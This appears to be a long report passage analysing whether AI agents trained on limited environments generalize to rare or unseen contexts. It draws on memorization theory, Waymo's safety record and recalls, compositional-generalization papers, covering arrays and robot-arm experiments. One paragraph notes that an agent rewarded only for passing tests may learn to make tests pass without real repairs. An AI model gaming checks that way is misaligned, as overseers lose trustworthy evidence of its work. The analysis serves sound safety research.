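Feldman's long-tail theory, set out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), starts from the observation that collections of images and text commonly follow power laws. Feldman argues that the main obstacle to an accurate model is a shortage of data on rare, atypical cases, and that mislabelled examples matter less. He also argues that memorization may be necessary for near-optimal accuracy. An algorithm memorizes an example if it labels it correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. An example that appears only once in the training data may be the only representative of a type that will come up again, and in a heavy-tailed distribution such types together make up a good deal of future use.

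If agents learned rare contexts only by memorizing them, the missing mass would roughly measure how often they were unprepared, because memorizing the right response to one odd context does not help with the thousands of others that the suite omitted. But the argument for memorization applies only to cases that a model cannot work out from its other examples, and the main dispute is over how many agent contexts are like that.

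Driving offers a closer comparison, because a car has to act in the world and a rare mistake can kill someone. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why a system learns so little about danger from ordinary driving data. Each training update relies on an average over many samples. Most samples contain no dangerous event, so they add noise but no information about safety. They prove, under a simplifying assumption, that if a share ρ of the samples contains dangerous events, an average over all the samples has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an average over only the dangerous ones. If one sample in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large.

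Testing is difficult for the same reason. A car as safe as a human driver would have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so validating its safety on the road takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Liu and Feng judged self-driving cars to be significantly less safe than human drivers at the time of writing.

That judgement is out of date. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo achieved this low average crash rate despite incomplete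 coverage of rare situations.

Rare situations have still caused trouble. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes, though nobody was hurt. Eight such incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo issued a second recall that day after a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Officers directing traffic and obstructed views are both common, but the combination called for a different response. The US road safety regulator is also investigating why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, mostly after a software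 update that the company had described as the fix.

The crash statistics and the recalls are compatible, because the human benchmarks exclude freeways and none of the closed-lane incidents caused a crash. An agent could have a similar record, doing excellently on average at common work but failing repeatedly in a few unusual contexts. Driving is easier in one respect, because a trip's goal and a car's controls hardly vary, whereas every customer can give an agent new tools and new goals. The driving record also provides almost no evidence about whether a capable system might pursue a harmful goal.

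### Choosing what to cover

A developer can train on the most common contexts first instead of sampling at random. If frequencies follow a power law with *a* = 1.25, the thousand most common contexts make up about 85 percent of all use, so training on those first would improve most customers' experience. A suite with exactly the 200,000 most common contexts would miss about 4 percent of use, compared with about 9 percent for 200,000 random draws. With *a* = 2, the missed share would fall proportionally much further, from 0.15 percent to 0.0003 percent. Choosing by frequency therefore gives a smaller proportional reduction when the tail is heavier, and the developer needs deployment data to know which contexts are common.

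Contexts that could lead to severe harm shouldn't be ranked by frequency. An irreversible payment under conflicting instructions may justify a thousand environments even if it comes up once in a million sessions. Developers can oversample such cases, which is the first remedy Liu and Feng propose for autonomous driving. They add that the sample of rare events should include near misses as well as crashes, because a system needs examples of avoiding danger. They also note that it is hard to decide which events to include.

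Simulation makes it much easier to oversample rare situations. Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that can generate tornadoes, flooded streets, stray elephants and trucks facing the wrong way, including situations its cars have never met. By then the company had driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Yet it issued a recall over flooding later that year, as Rivers notes, in addition to the one over closed lanes. This suggests that covering a category such as floods is easier than covering all the forms it takes on the road. It doesn't show that the simulations were useless, because nobody knows how many failures they prevented.

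Agent developers face the same problem when they choose which rare contexts to build. Once somebody has described the billing repair with invoices due at six, developers can generate a thousand variations of it. The combinations that nobody has thought of are harder, and a random sample of real use will contain few of them.

Many of those combinations consist of common parts, though, and an agent that has learned the parts may handle them without further training. Memorizing rare examples might even help, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorized separately. The missing mass is therefore an upper limit on how often an agent fails because a context is new, and the agent would reach that limit only if it failed in every new context.

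## When can a learner master all combinations from a few?

Training may not need to cover every combination, because an agent could learn a rule from some combinations and apply it to the rest. Learning theorists have proved that this works for certain kinds of task, and under the right conditions 87 training tasks are enough for a million. But the proofs depend on assumptions about how the parts of a task fit together, and some of these come close to assuming that what an agent learns from some combinations will carry over to the others.

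### Counting rules instead of contexts

Suppose a learner sees *m* random contexts, each with the right action attached. It then picks any rule that fits them all from a class of *N* candidates, one of which is correct. A rule that is wrong in more than a share ε of contexts fits all *m* examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than *e*^(−ε*m*). The probability that any such bad rule survives is therefore less than *N*·*e*^(−ε*m*), and this is at most δ if

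*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

The number of possible contexts doesn't appear in the formula. Only the number of rules matters, and only through its logarithm.

Six factors with twenty values each form 64 million combinations. In this example, the agent should either go ahead or ask first in each combination. The table shows how many random examples guarantee an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

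| Number of factors the right answer may depend on | Rules in the class (at most) | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| one | 6 × 2²⁰ | about 370 |
| two jointly | 15 × 2⁴⁰⁰ | about 5,700 |
| three jointly | 20 × 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | about 111,000 |
| all six jointly | 2^64,000,000 | about 887 million |

A seventh factor would multiply the number of contexts by twenty but add at most about a dozen to the examples needed in each of the first three rows. In the last row, the class contains every possible rule, and the learner needs more examples than there are contexts, so it gains nothing over memorizing the answer for each context.

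Many classes have infinitely many rules, so theorists measure their complexity by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible way of assigning two labels. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that the best possible learner needs (*d* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε examples, up to a constant factor. Earlier work had established this number as a lower bound, and Hanneke found a learner that achieves it.

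All these results measure error on the same distribution that supplied the examples, and deployment has a different distribution. A rule is no more complex in a customer's office than in a training suite, but without a shared distribution, low complexity no longer guarantees a low error. If contexts are up to ten times as common in deployment as in training, an error of 5 percent could rise to 50 percent. If the suite omits a context, the bound doesn't limit the learner's error there.

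*A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of error. The first is the gap between a learner's error on its training examples and its error on the trained combinations as a whole, which shrinks towards zero with more examples of those combinations. The second is the gap between its error on trained combinations and its error on untrained ones, which can remain just as large. A developer who adds another thousand bugs from familiar codebases may be narrowing only the first gap.

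### A million tasks from 87

To close the second gap, trained and untrained combinations must share some structure. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with *T* steps, each performing one of *D* possible operations, which gives *D*ᵀ tasks. One of its examples is translating a word through a chain of languages, such as English to French to German and back to French. With ten languages to choose from at each of six steps, there are a million (10⁶) chains.

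Their theorem concerns a learner that trains on at least

*D* × ln(100 × *D* × *T*)

tasks chosen at random, with unlimited examples of each. Given some demonstrations of a new task, it identifies all the operations in that task with a failure probability of at most 2 percent. For *D* = 10 and *T* = 6 the formula gives 10 × ln 6,000, or 87 training tasks. Doubling the number of steps to twelve raises the number of possible tasks to a trillion and the number of training tasks to 94.

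The formula is based on how many random tasks it takes to include every operation at every step. The probability that a given operation is missing from a given step in all *n* training tasks is (1 − 1/*D*)ⁿ, which is less than *e*^(−*n*/*D*). There are *D* × *T* operation-step pairs, 60 in this case. With *n* = *D* × ln(100 × *D* × *T*), the probability that any of them is missing is below 1 percent. So the theorem relies on each operation appearing at each step in training, and it doesn't need any particular combination of two or more operations to appear.

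This is enough only because of an assumption the paper calls compositional identifiability. The learner has a finite list of candidate operations for each step. Whatever operations came before, any wrong candidate must produce a detectably different distribution of outputs from the right one, and any two of the *D* real operations must differ by at least a fixed amount *c*. With enough examples, the learner can then always rule out a wrong candidate.

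The assumption is mild for translation chains, but it rules out the kind of ambiguity behind the worry's third premise. For example, the billing agent could learn either "send the invoices on time" or "send the invoices on time unless a billing fault is open". These two operations produce identical outputs after any series of steps that doesn't reveal a fault. If the suite contains only such series, no number of examples will distinguish the two, and the theorem doesn't apply.

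The learner also gets demonstrations of each new task. It needs 2 × ln(100 × *T* × *n*) ÷ *c*² of them, where *n* is the number of training tasks. With *c* = 0.5, the value that Abedsoltan and colleagues derive for one of their test problems, the learner in our example happens to need 87 demonstrations as well. With *c* = 0.1, it would need about 2,200. An agent in deployment seldom gets even one. A request that spells out the steps can serve the same purpose, but nobody at the billing firm has told the agent what to do about invoices when a fault is open.

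The theorem shows only that some suitable learner exists. To test whether a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can be such a learner, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained small ones on parity problems. Each task has a secret set of positions in a string of bits, and the right answer depends on whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The model sees solved examples and must give the answer for a new string.

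Choosing two secret positions among ten bits gives 45 possible tasks. Models that answered directly did little better than chance on new tasks, no matter how many tasks they had trained on. Models that wrote down a running result after each secret position got nearly all of the new tasks right. According to the theory, this is because a direct answer is one step with 45 possible operations, whereas writing down the running results splits the task into two steps with at most ten possible operations each.

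The results held up on larger problems. With fifteen bits and seven secret positions there are 6,435 tasks, and a model trained on about 122 of them was more than 95 percent accurate on the others. For sums that mix additions and multiplications, a few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of over 33 million. The translation chains also worked, but the number of training tasks they needed grew in proportion to their length, much faster than the logarithmic growth in the theorem. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate from step to step. If so, a two-hundred-step job would be much harder than the formula implies.

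Accuracy on unseen tasks depended heavily on which tasks were left out of training. In a version with ten bits and three secret positions, the researchers removed every task whose second secret position was number 5. The remaining 100 of the 120 possible tasks still included number 5 as the first or third secret position, but accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6 percent, no better than guessing. When the researchers instead removed every task that used positions 4 and 6 together, accuracy on the removed tasks was 96.2 percent. The model could handle a new pairing of familiar positions, but not a position it had never seen in that place in the sequence. A training suite can therefore contain most of the possible combinations and still fail to prepare an agent for the rest.

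### Representations that add up

A network can handle new combinations of familiar parts if it stores the parts separately. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to produce an answer. The representation is additive, or linearly factored, if the list for a combination is the sum of one list for each part, so that the list for a red square is the list for "red" plus the list for "square". Such a network can compute the representation of a blue square without having been trained on one, because blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle.

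Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that a learner can classify every combination correctly after seeing only two for each value, such as red or square. This holds if the learner represents each combination as the sum of its values' vectors, and if those vectors are sufficiently independent. With twenty colours and twenty shapes, 40 of the 400 combinations would be enough.

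They also tested whether image networks learn such representations on their own. In the basic experiments, each of two properties, such as colour and shape, had three values, and each value appeared in two training combinations. The networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had trained on, but on new ones their accuracy fell by 27 to 95 percent for the worst-affected properties. Each dataset also had a property that the networks still recognized fairly well. The conditions favoured the networks, because the researchers picked the version of each one that did best on the test itself.

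More images of the same combinations helped little. With one training combination per value, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 percent even with four times as much data. More variety helped, whether from extra values or extra combinations of the same values. Networks trained on less than about 10 percent of all combinations relied on accidental features. At moderate coverage, they could tell the values apart but did not represent them additively, and accuracy on new combinations reached 60 to 80 percent. The representations became strongly additive only above about 75 percent coverage, where accuracy exceeded 90 percent on most of the datasets.

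This weakens the reply considerably. Two combinations per value are enough once the representation is additive, but these networks needed most of the combinations to develop one. Pretraining could supply the representation instead, which is the more relevant case for agents. Uselis and colleagues found that large pretrained image models did better than networks trained from scratch. After training on two combinations per value, the pretrained models could classify some properties in new combinations with over 90 percent accuracy, but they were much less reliable for other properties.

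In the follow-up *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask whether a model could generalize in some other way. They prove, for properties with two values each, that a model with a linear readout must have additive representations if every suitable training set is to lead to the same correct answers. The directions that encode different properties must also be at right angles, so that changing one property doesn't affect the others. In that setting, *k* properties with *n* values each may need only 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) training combinations, which are a starting combination and every combination that differs from it in one property. For six properties with twenty values each, that is 115 of 64 million combinations.

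Actual models only partly meet the condition. In the pretrained image models tested, sums of separate parts accounted for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the variation in the relevant representations. Models whose representations were closer to additive also did better on new combinations.

### What adding up cannot do

These image experiments test whether a model recognizes the parts of a combination. An agent also has to decide what to do about them, and a learner that recognizes every part may still combine them incorrectly. In the billing case, for example, a context scores +1 if the agent should send the invoices and −1 if it shouldn't. Without a request from finance, the score is −1 whether or not there is a fault, so the fault appears to make no difference. With a request and no fault, the score is +1, so the request adds 2. A purely additive learner trained on these three contexts scores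 the fault and the request together at −1 + 0 + 2 = +1, and wrongly sends the invoices.

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) work out which tasks kernel models can solve. These models keep a fixed representation and learn only how much weight to give each part of it. They are simple enough to analyse exactly, and under some conditions they approximate how neural networks learn. If the representation treats all parts of the input alike, the model's answer to a new combination is a sum with one term for each value in the combination and one for each smaller combination of those values that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

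With two factors, a new combination contains no smaller combinations, so the model can only add the two separate values. It therefore can't learn to tell in general whether two things match. For any items A and D, an additive model's scores for AA and DD have the same total as its scores for AD and DA, because both totals contain the same four numbers. The model can't rate matching pairs high and mismatched ones low. An agent has to make this kind of judgement when it checks whether the person asking for a refund owns the account.

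With three factors, a model can learn some real interactions without training on every full combination. Suppose an instruction determines which of two features the agent should use. If training includes each instruction with each value of each feature, the model can add up its scores for those pairs and get new combinations of the two features right.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found two ways a model can fail even on tasks that a sum can solve. In one, which they call a memorization leak, the model may store part of each training answer under the full combination, where it doesn't help with new combinations. In one addition task with the numbers −4 to 4, a model learned every sum that included a zero perfectly, but its answers to the other sums were two thirds of the correct size.

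The other failure is learning a shortcut. In the hardest version of the task with instructions, the instruction alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Some models relied on it, memorized the exceptions, and got every new combination wrong. Three kinds of deep image network trained on picture versions of the same task all did worse than chance, because they had learned a rule that fit the training data well but gave wrong answers outside it.

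Unlike kernel models, agents can change their representations as they learn. Lippl and Stachenfeld note that other learning mechanisms could overcome these limits, but they did not test large language models. Still, a network with the right parts can fail on new combinations because of its training set.

### Two limits on learning from few examples

Every learner needs assumptions about how parts combine. Fu and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for compositional generalization. Averaged over every possible rule for combining the parts, all learners that fit the trained combinations do equally well at finding the true rule, and none beats a random choice among the rules it can represent. For every rule under which the billing agent should hold the invoices, another rule agrees on all the trained combinations but requires the agent to send them, so a learner that does well under one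 rule does worse under the other.

The theorem gives all these rules equal weight, but in the real world some are more likely than others. Software, offices and languages are highly regular, so a learner that expects regularity will usually be right. Agents may therefore succeed despite the theorem, but an argument that they will must include some claim about the tasks, because their being good learners is not enough to establish it.

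Fu and colleagues also describe tasks that a learner can solve. In these tasks, each factor must act in the same way whatever the value of the other, every value must appear somewhere in training, and the trained combinations must be enough to work out the effect of changing each factor. When one factor changes the effect of another, they call this a generative effect, which is close to what this report calls an interaction. Their example is multiplication, where raising *b* by one adds *a* to the product, so the effect of *b* depends on *a*.

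Generative effects sometimes disappear under a better description. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a learner that represents numbers by their logarithms can treat multiplication as addition. Similarly, an agent that already has the concept of "requests that would be harmful while this fault is open" could treat it as a single property. How strongly factors interact therefore depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

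The other limit applies to one way of learning, pattern matching. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies two-step tasks. The first two tokens determine a hidden intermediate result, which together with a third token determines the answer. With *n* possible tokens there are *n*³ inputs. The researchers assigned each step's outputs to its inputs at random, so the learner had no regularity to exploit within a step.

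The learner can notice which beginnings are interchangeable. Suppose the pairs "3, 8" and "5, 1" give the same answer when followed by 2, and again when followed by 7. The learner may conclude that they lead to the same intermediate result, and then use what it knows about "3, 8, 4" to answer "5, 1, 4". The number *k* is how many shared contexts the learner requires before it treats two beginnings as equivalent. In this example it has two, the 2 and the 7.

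Chang and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind needs about *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*) random examples to answer correctly on every new combination of steps it has seen separately. With 1,000 tokens, there are a billion inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives 1 million examples for *k* = 1, 5.6 million for *k* = 2 and 10 million for *k* = 3. However much evidence *k* the learner requires, the number never exceeds about 32 million, or 3.2 percent of the inputs. These are small shares of the inputs, but much larger than 87 tasks out of a million.

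Experimental results were close to the theory. For transformers on the two-step task, the number of examples needed grew as *n*^2.26, and making the model twenty times larger left the exponent essentially unchanged. For a three-step task, the exponent was 2.58. With 50 tokens, models abruptly began to succeed on new combinations at around 20,000 examples, about a third of the roughly 61,000 inputs available for training. Models learned inputs with more supporting contexts sooner, and a single shared context was rarely enough in practice. Chang and colleagues point out that rare combinations have few supporting contexts, so a pattern matcher does worse when the distribution is heavy-tailed, even if the parts are familiar.

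Here too, writing out the intermediate result cut the exponent for three steps, from 2.58 to 1.76. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that models on a varied set of tasks needed fewer training combinations when they worked step by step. Agents do much of their work this way, since each command returns a visible result.

However, models that wrote out their steps still did not fully solve a harder version of the two-step task, in which the second token affects the answer directly as well as through the intermediate result. Two beginnings can then produce the same intermediate result but require different answers. Without written steps, models failed on new combinations even after training on nearly all the others. The billing fault has this structure because it determines which code the agent should repair and also directly affects whether the invoices should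 go out.

### Learning one rule and using it again

Chang and colleagues chose random tables to isolate pattern matching, and they acknowledge that real tasks offer other ways to generalize. An operation may have a general property, such as giving the same result whichever order its inputs come in. The same operation may also recur at different steps, so what a model learns at one step applies at the others. In column addition, for example, the rule for carrying is the same in every column.

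*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier long tasks can be to learn when every step follows the same rule. In the paper's model, that rule combines the current state with the next input to produce a new state. Any stretch of a long computation is then a complete short computation, and a learner can join short solutions into long ones.

Suppose a model gets a ten-step block right half the time. If its successes are independent, it will complete a two-hundred-step task about once in a million attempts, so reinforcement learning on the whole task would have almost no successes to reinforce. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner can instead practise on short blocks, check the outcomes, and build up to longer ones. The starting model then needs a reasonable chance of success only on the short blocks.

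The proof requires the current state to contain everything from the past that still matters. In a two-hundred-step agent job, this condition holds only if the agent's working notes contain all of this. If the request from finance arrives at step 20 and the agent finds the fault at step 90, the notes must still include both at step 190. Otherwise, the agent will correctly apply its rule to the wrong state.

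### The conditions for an agent

A learner can master all combinations from a few if the parts are familiar, the rule for combining them is stable, and the learner finds that rule. Whether agents meet these conditions depends on the particular suite and model, but the theory gives us three things to check.

The easiest condition to meet is that each value appears in training, at least for known factors, because there are far fewer values than combinations. But none of these guarantees apply to a context with even one new value, and when there are many factors, such contexts can be common even if each factor's value is nearly always familiar. An agent may still cope if, for example, a new tool resembles an old one, but then it relies on similarity between values rather than on recombining them.

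A stable rule can include interactions, as the task with instructions showed, provided that training reveals them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives a guarantee for new tasks in which two familiar skills meet at a shared decision. The guarantee requires that training included a choice at that point compatible with both skills. For example, debugging and sending invoices meet at the decision whether to send. If nothing in the training suite connected a known fault with an outgoing message, the guarantee does not apply, even if the agent is excellent at both jobs. Developers can look for such shared decisions without building every full combination. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), the number of trained pairs of values helped explain success on new tasks.

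Finding the rule is the hardest condition to check, because a developer sees only the agent's behaviour and the rewards it earns. Most of the theorems above also assume that the learner receives correct answers, whereas an agent's verifier usually reports only whether the final result passed. That is often enough to teach competence, since an agent with a poor rule for fixing bugs will leave some unfixed and lose reward. But it may not be enough to teach good conduct, because an agent that aims only to make the tests pass may lose no reward. Adding more environments will not change that unless at least one has a verifier that can distinguish a real repair from a change that only makes the tests pass.

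## How many combinations must be trained when the parts affect one another?

A training suite can be small if it only has to contain every value of each factor, but it is impossible to build if it has to contain every combination. Most agent work probably requires something in between, because some factors change what the agent should do about others, but all of them are unlikely to do so at once. Software testers have had the same problem for decades and know roughly how many cases it takes to include every pair of values, every triple, and so on.

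### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of cases in which every combination of values of any *t* factors appears at least once. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with four settings that can each be 0 or 1. There are 16 configurations, but five are enough to include all four pairs of values (00, 01, 10 and 11) for any two settings: 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. This works because each case contains several pairs at once. With ten factors, a single case contains 45 pairs.

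Suppose there are *k* factors with *v* values each. Any *t* of them have *v*ᵗ combinations and each case contains only one of these, so the array needs at least *v*ᵗ cases. To see how many are enough, choose *N* cases at random. The probability that a particular combination of *t* values is missing from all of them is (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ, which is less than *e*^(−*N*/*v*ᵗ). If there are *C* ways to choose *t* factors from *k*, there are *C* × *v*ᵗ combinations to include, and on average fewer than one is missing when *N* reaches

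*v*ᵗ × ln(*C* × *v*ᵗ)

If the average number of missed combinations is below one, at least one selection of *N* cases misses none. For fixed *t* and *v*, the *N* needed to bring the average below one grows with the logarithm of *k*, whereas the number of full combinations is *v*ᵏ.

Ten factors with four values each can be combined in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. The formula gives about 105 cases to cover all pairs, but a careful construction needs only 24. The table shows the best results that *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists for this example.

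| Factors covered jointly (*t*) | Proven lower limit | Smallest array known in 2010 | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 24 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 76 | 112 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 304 | 508 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1,216 | 2,044 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 4,864 | 11,197 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 16,448 | 53,428 | 5.1% |
| 8 | 65,792 | 116,281 | 11% |
| 9 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

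Up to *t* = 7, each extra interacting factor makes the array four to five and a half times as large. Adding factors without raising *t* enlarges it much less. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* (2008) gives sizes for arrays that cover all four-way combinations of factors with six values each. Ten factors need 3,713 cases, and 163 factors need 13,983.

Colbourn and colleagues give an array of 196,436 cases that includes every four-way combination of eight factors with twenty values each, like those used earlier. A suite of 200,000 environments could therefore contain every four-way combination, even though it would cover less than a thousandth of a percent of the 25.6 billion full combinations. Covering every five-way combination would take at least 3.2 million environments. The developer would also need to be able to set every factor freely, which is hard with environments made from existing code.

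### How many factors does it take to make software fail?

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once for a program to fail. For example, the count is two if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes.

Failures needed few conditions in every kind of software studied. In 329 error reports from a NASA data system, 67 percent of failures needed one condition, 93 percent needed at most two, and 98 percent needed at most three. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70 percent of failures, and no failure needed more than six.

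NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations. In several studies, this found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though NIST warns that there is no guarantee. If agents followed the same rule, the number of full combinations would hardly matter.

There are reasons to doubt that these findings apply to AI agents. The program in these studies that most resembles an agent is NASA's Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's operations without human intervention. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80 percent of the bugs in two categories concerned with finding correct plans, but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when a program's behaviour depends on complex sequences of events.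 An agent's behaviour nearly always depends on such sequences, because its earlier steps are part of its context.

The data may also understate how many conditions some failures need. The medical study classified only 109 of 342 recalls because the other reports lacked enough detail. A failure that needs eight conditions at once will seldom occur, and investigators may not be able to reproduce it when it does.

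A test suite can miss even a failure with a single cause if it omits the value that triggers the failure. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its software failed to convert a horizontal velocity that was higher than its predecessor's. No array built from the predecessor's range of velocities would have included that value.

### Finding a fault and teaching a rule

A tester looks for faults in rules that a programmer has already written. The same code runs in many configurations, so it is usually right even in those that nobody has tested. If a pair of settings causes a fault, one run with that pair may expose it, and the programmer can then fix it permanently. Training, by contrast, has to produce the rules. A single rewarded attempt changes the model only slightly, and the reward doesn't identify which features of the case made the action right.

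A set of cases that is complete for a tester can be inadequate for a learner. For example, if three factors have four values each, sixteen cases can contain every pair of values from different factors exactly once. Whatever the right answers to those cases are, a rule that depends only on the first two factors can fit all sixteen, because no pair of their values appears twice. So can a rule that depends only on the first and third factors, or only on the second and third. These rules may disagree about the other 48 combinations, and the sixteen cases give no reason to prefer any of them.

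Suppose the right answer depends on the first two factors. The sixteen cases then include every pair of values that matters, which is enough for a tester. A learner doesn't know which pairs those are, so it needs to see them again with different values of the third factor. The earlier bound of about 5,700 random examples, for a rule that depends on two of six factors with twenty values each, reflects the need for these extra examples, since including every pair once takes only 400 cases or slightly more.

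Sixteen cases are much more informative if only one factor matters. Each value of that factor appears four times, each time with different values of the other two, so a rule that relies on the wrong factor will usually get some cases wrong.

### Robots that learn from a quarter of the tasks

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* tested pair coverage on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. The arm learned by imitating demonstrations, so training used no rewards or verifiers.

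The researchers, most of them at Berkeley, began with a bound on the generalization gap, which is the difference between the model's average loss (a measure of its error) on the test tasks and on the training tasks. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and *M*. For any chosen part of the instruction, such as the object, the gap is at most *M* times the sum of three distances between training and test:

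- the marginal shift, or how much the frequencies of the objects differ;
- the instruction-compositional shift, or how much the mix of containers and buttons that go with a given object differs;
- the context-action shift, or how much the scenes and demonstrated actions differ for the same full instruction.

Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The bound helps sort the possible causes of failure, but it doesn't predict how well the robot will do. Suppose the robot trains equally on sixteen tasks that contain every pair once, and the test uses all 64 equally. For each object, training then includes only four of the sixteen container-button combinations, which makes the second distance 1.5. The bound is therefore at least 1.5*M*, but a loss between 0 and *M* can't produce a gap larger than *M*. With only four training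 tasks, the distance is only slightly larger, at 1.875.

The robot's actual performance changed far more. Every training set in the table included all the objects, containers and buttons, and had the same total number of demonstrations.

| Training tasks | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on new tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.83% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
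| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The loss on trained tasks was nearly the same in all three cases, so a developer could not tell from that alone which robot could handle new tasks. Among training sets of the same size, the robot generally did better on a new task if it had seen more of the task's pairs, such as its object with its container.

The researchers then built a set of sixteen tasks in which every pair of values appears exactly once. A robot trained on these succeeded in 78.2 percent of attempts on the other 48 tasks, while a robot trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6 percent overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the sixteen tasks worked better than training on all 64, because the robot saw more demonstrations of each task.

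This is strong evidence that training doesn't have to include every combination, but the three subtasks were independent. The button to press doesn't depend on the object, so the robot had no interactions between subtasks to learn. Varying the pairs probably helped by keeping the robot from learning accidental associations, which are hard to avoid when a particular object always goes in the same container during training.

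Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first trained the robot on four of the 64 tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and button. It did well on those four but succeeded at only 0.4 percent of attempts on the other 60. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate on those 60 rose to 54.7 percent. A robot trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The first robot had apparently learned to grasp, place and press from the four original tasks, but not to follow a new combination of instructions.

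By the time the robot reached 54.7 percent, it had seen one demonstration of every task in the test. The figure therefore shows how little extra data a developer needs to repair known gaps, not whether the robot could handle tasks it had never seen. The repair also lowered success on the original four tasks. The same extra training could worsen the performance of a robot that had already trained on the sixteen well-chosen tasks.

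### When the parts depend on each other

In a second kind of task, the robot had to put two objects into two different containers. The instruction named both objects and the second container, but not the first container. To choose an allowed container for the first object, the robot had to consider where the second object would go.

The researchers used 36 such tasks and always trained on 12 of them, but varied how many of the 12 possible pairs of first object and second container appeared in training. With more of these pairs, the robot succeeded more often on new tasks and less often put the first object in the container reserved for the second. On the trained tasks, however, training on fewer pairs gave higher success and fewer violations, probably because the robot got more practice with each pair. A developer who chose the robot with the best scores on its training tasks could therefore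 choose the one that violated the constraint most often on new tasks.

Success was also much lower than with independent subtasks. In one set of trials, the robot succeeded at about 62 percent of attempts on trained tasks and 16 percent on new ones. The interaction isn't the only reason, because the instruction was also vaguer. In a simpler task, just leaving out the container's name reduced success from 71 to 50 percent.

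The study also tested splitting the job into stages and giving the robot only the instruction for the current stage. This worked well for independent subtasks, even after training on few combinations. It couldn't work for the two-container task, because the robot wasn't told which container to avoid when placing the first object. A robot that saw the full instruction broke the rule far less often. The same problem could arise in a harness that divides a job among several agents. If the billing firm's harness gives one agent the invoices and another the bug, and doesn't pass news of the fault to the first agent, no amount of training on combinations will help that agent hold the invoices.

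It is unclear how far these results apply to language-model agents. The robot's policy learned from scratch, apart from a pretrained image encoder, whereas an agent already knows a great deal about how instructions combine. But three or four short subtasks are much simpler than office work, and the researchers expect that longer tasks may need coverage of triples or larger combinations. They also trained on human demonstrations of 9 of 27 combinations, but the success rates of 11.7 percent on trained combinations and 13.0 percent on new ones are too low to support much of a conclusion.

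### A map of what the model has practised

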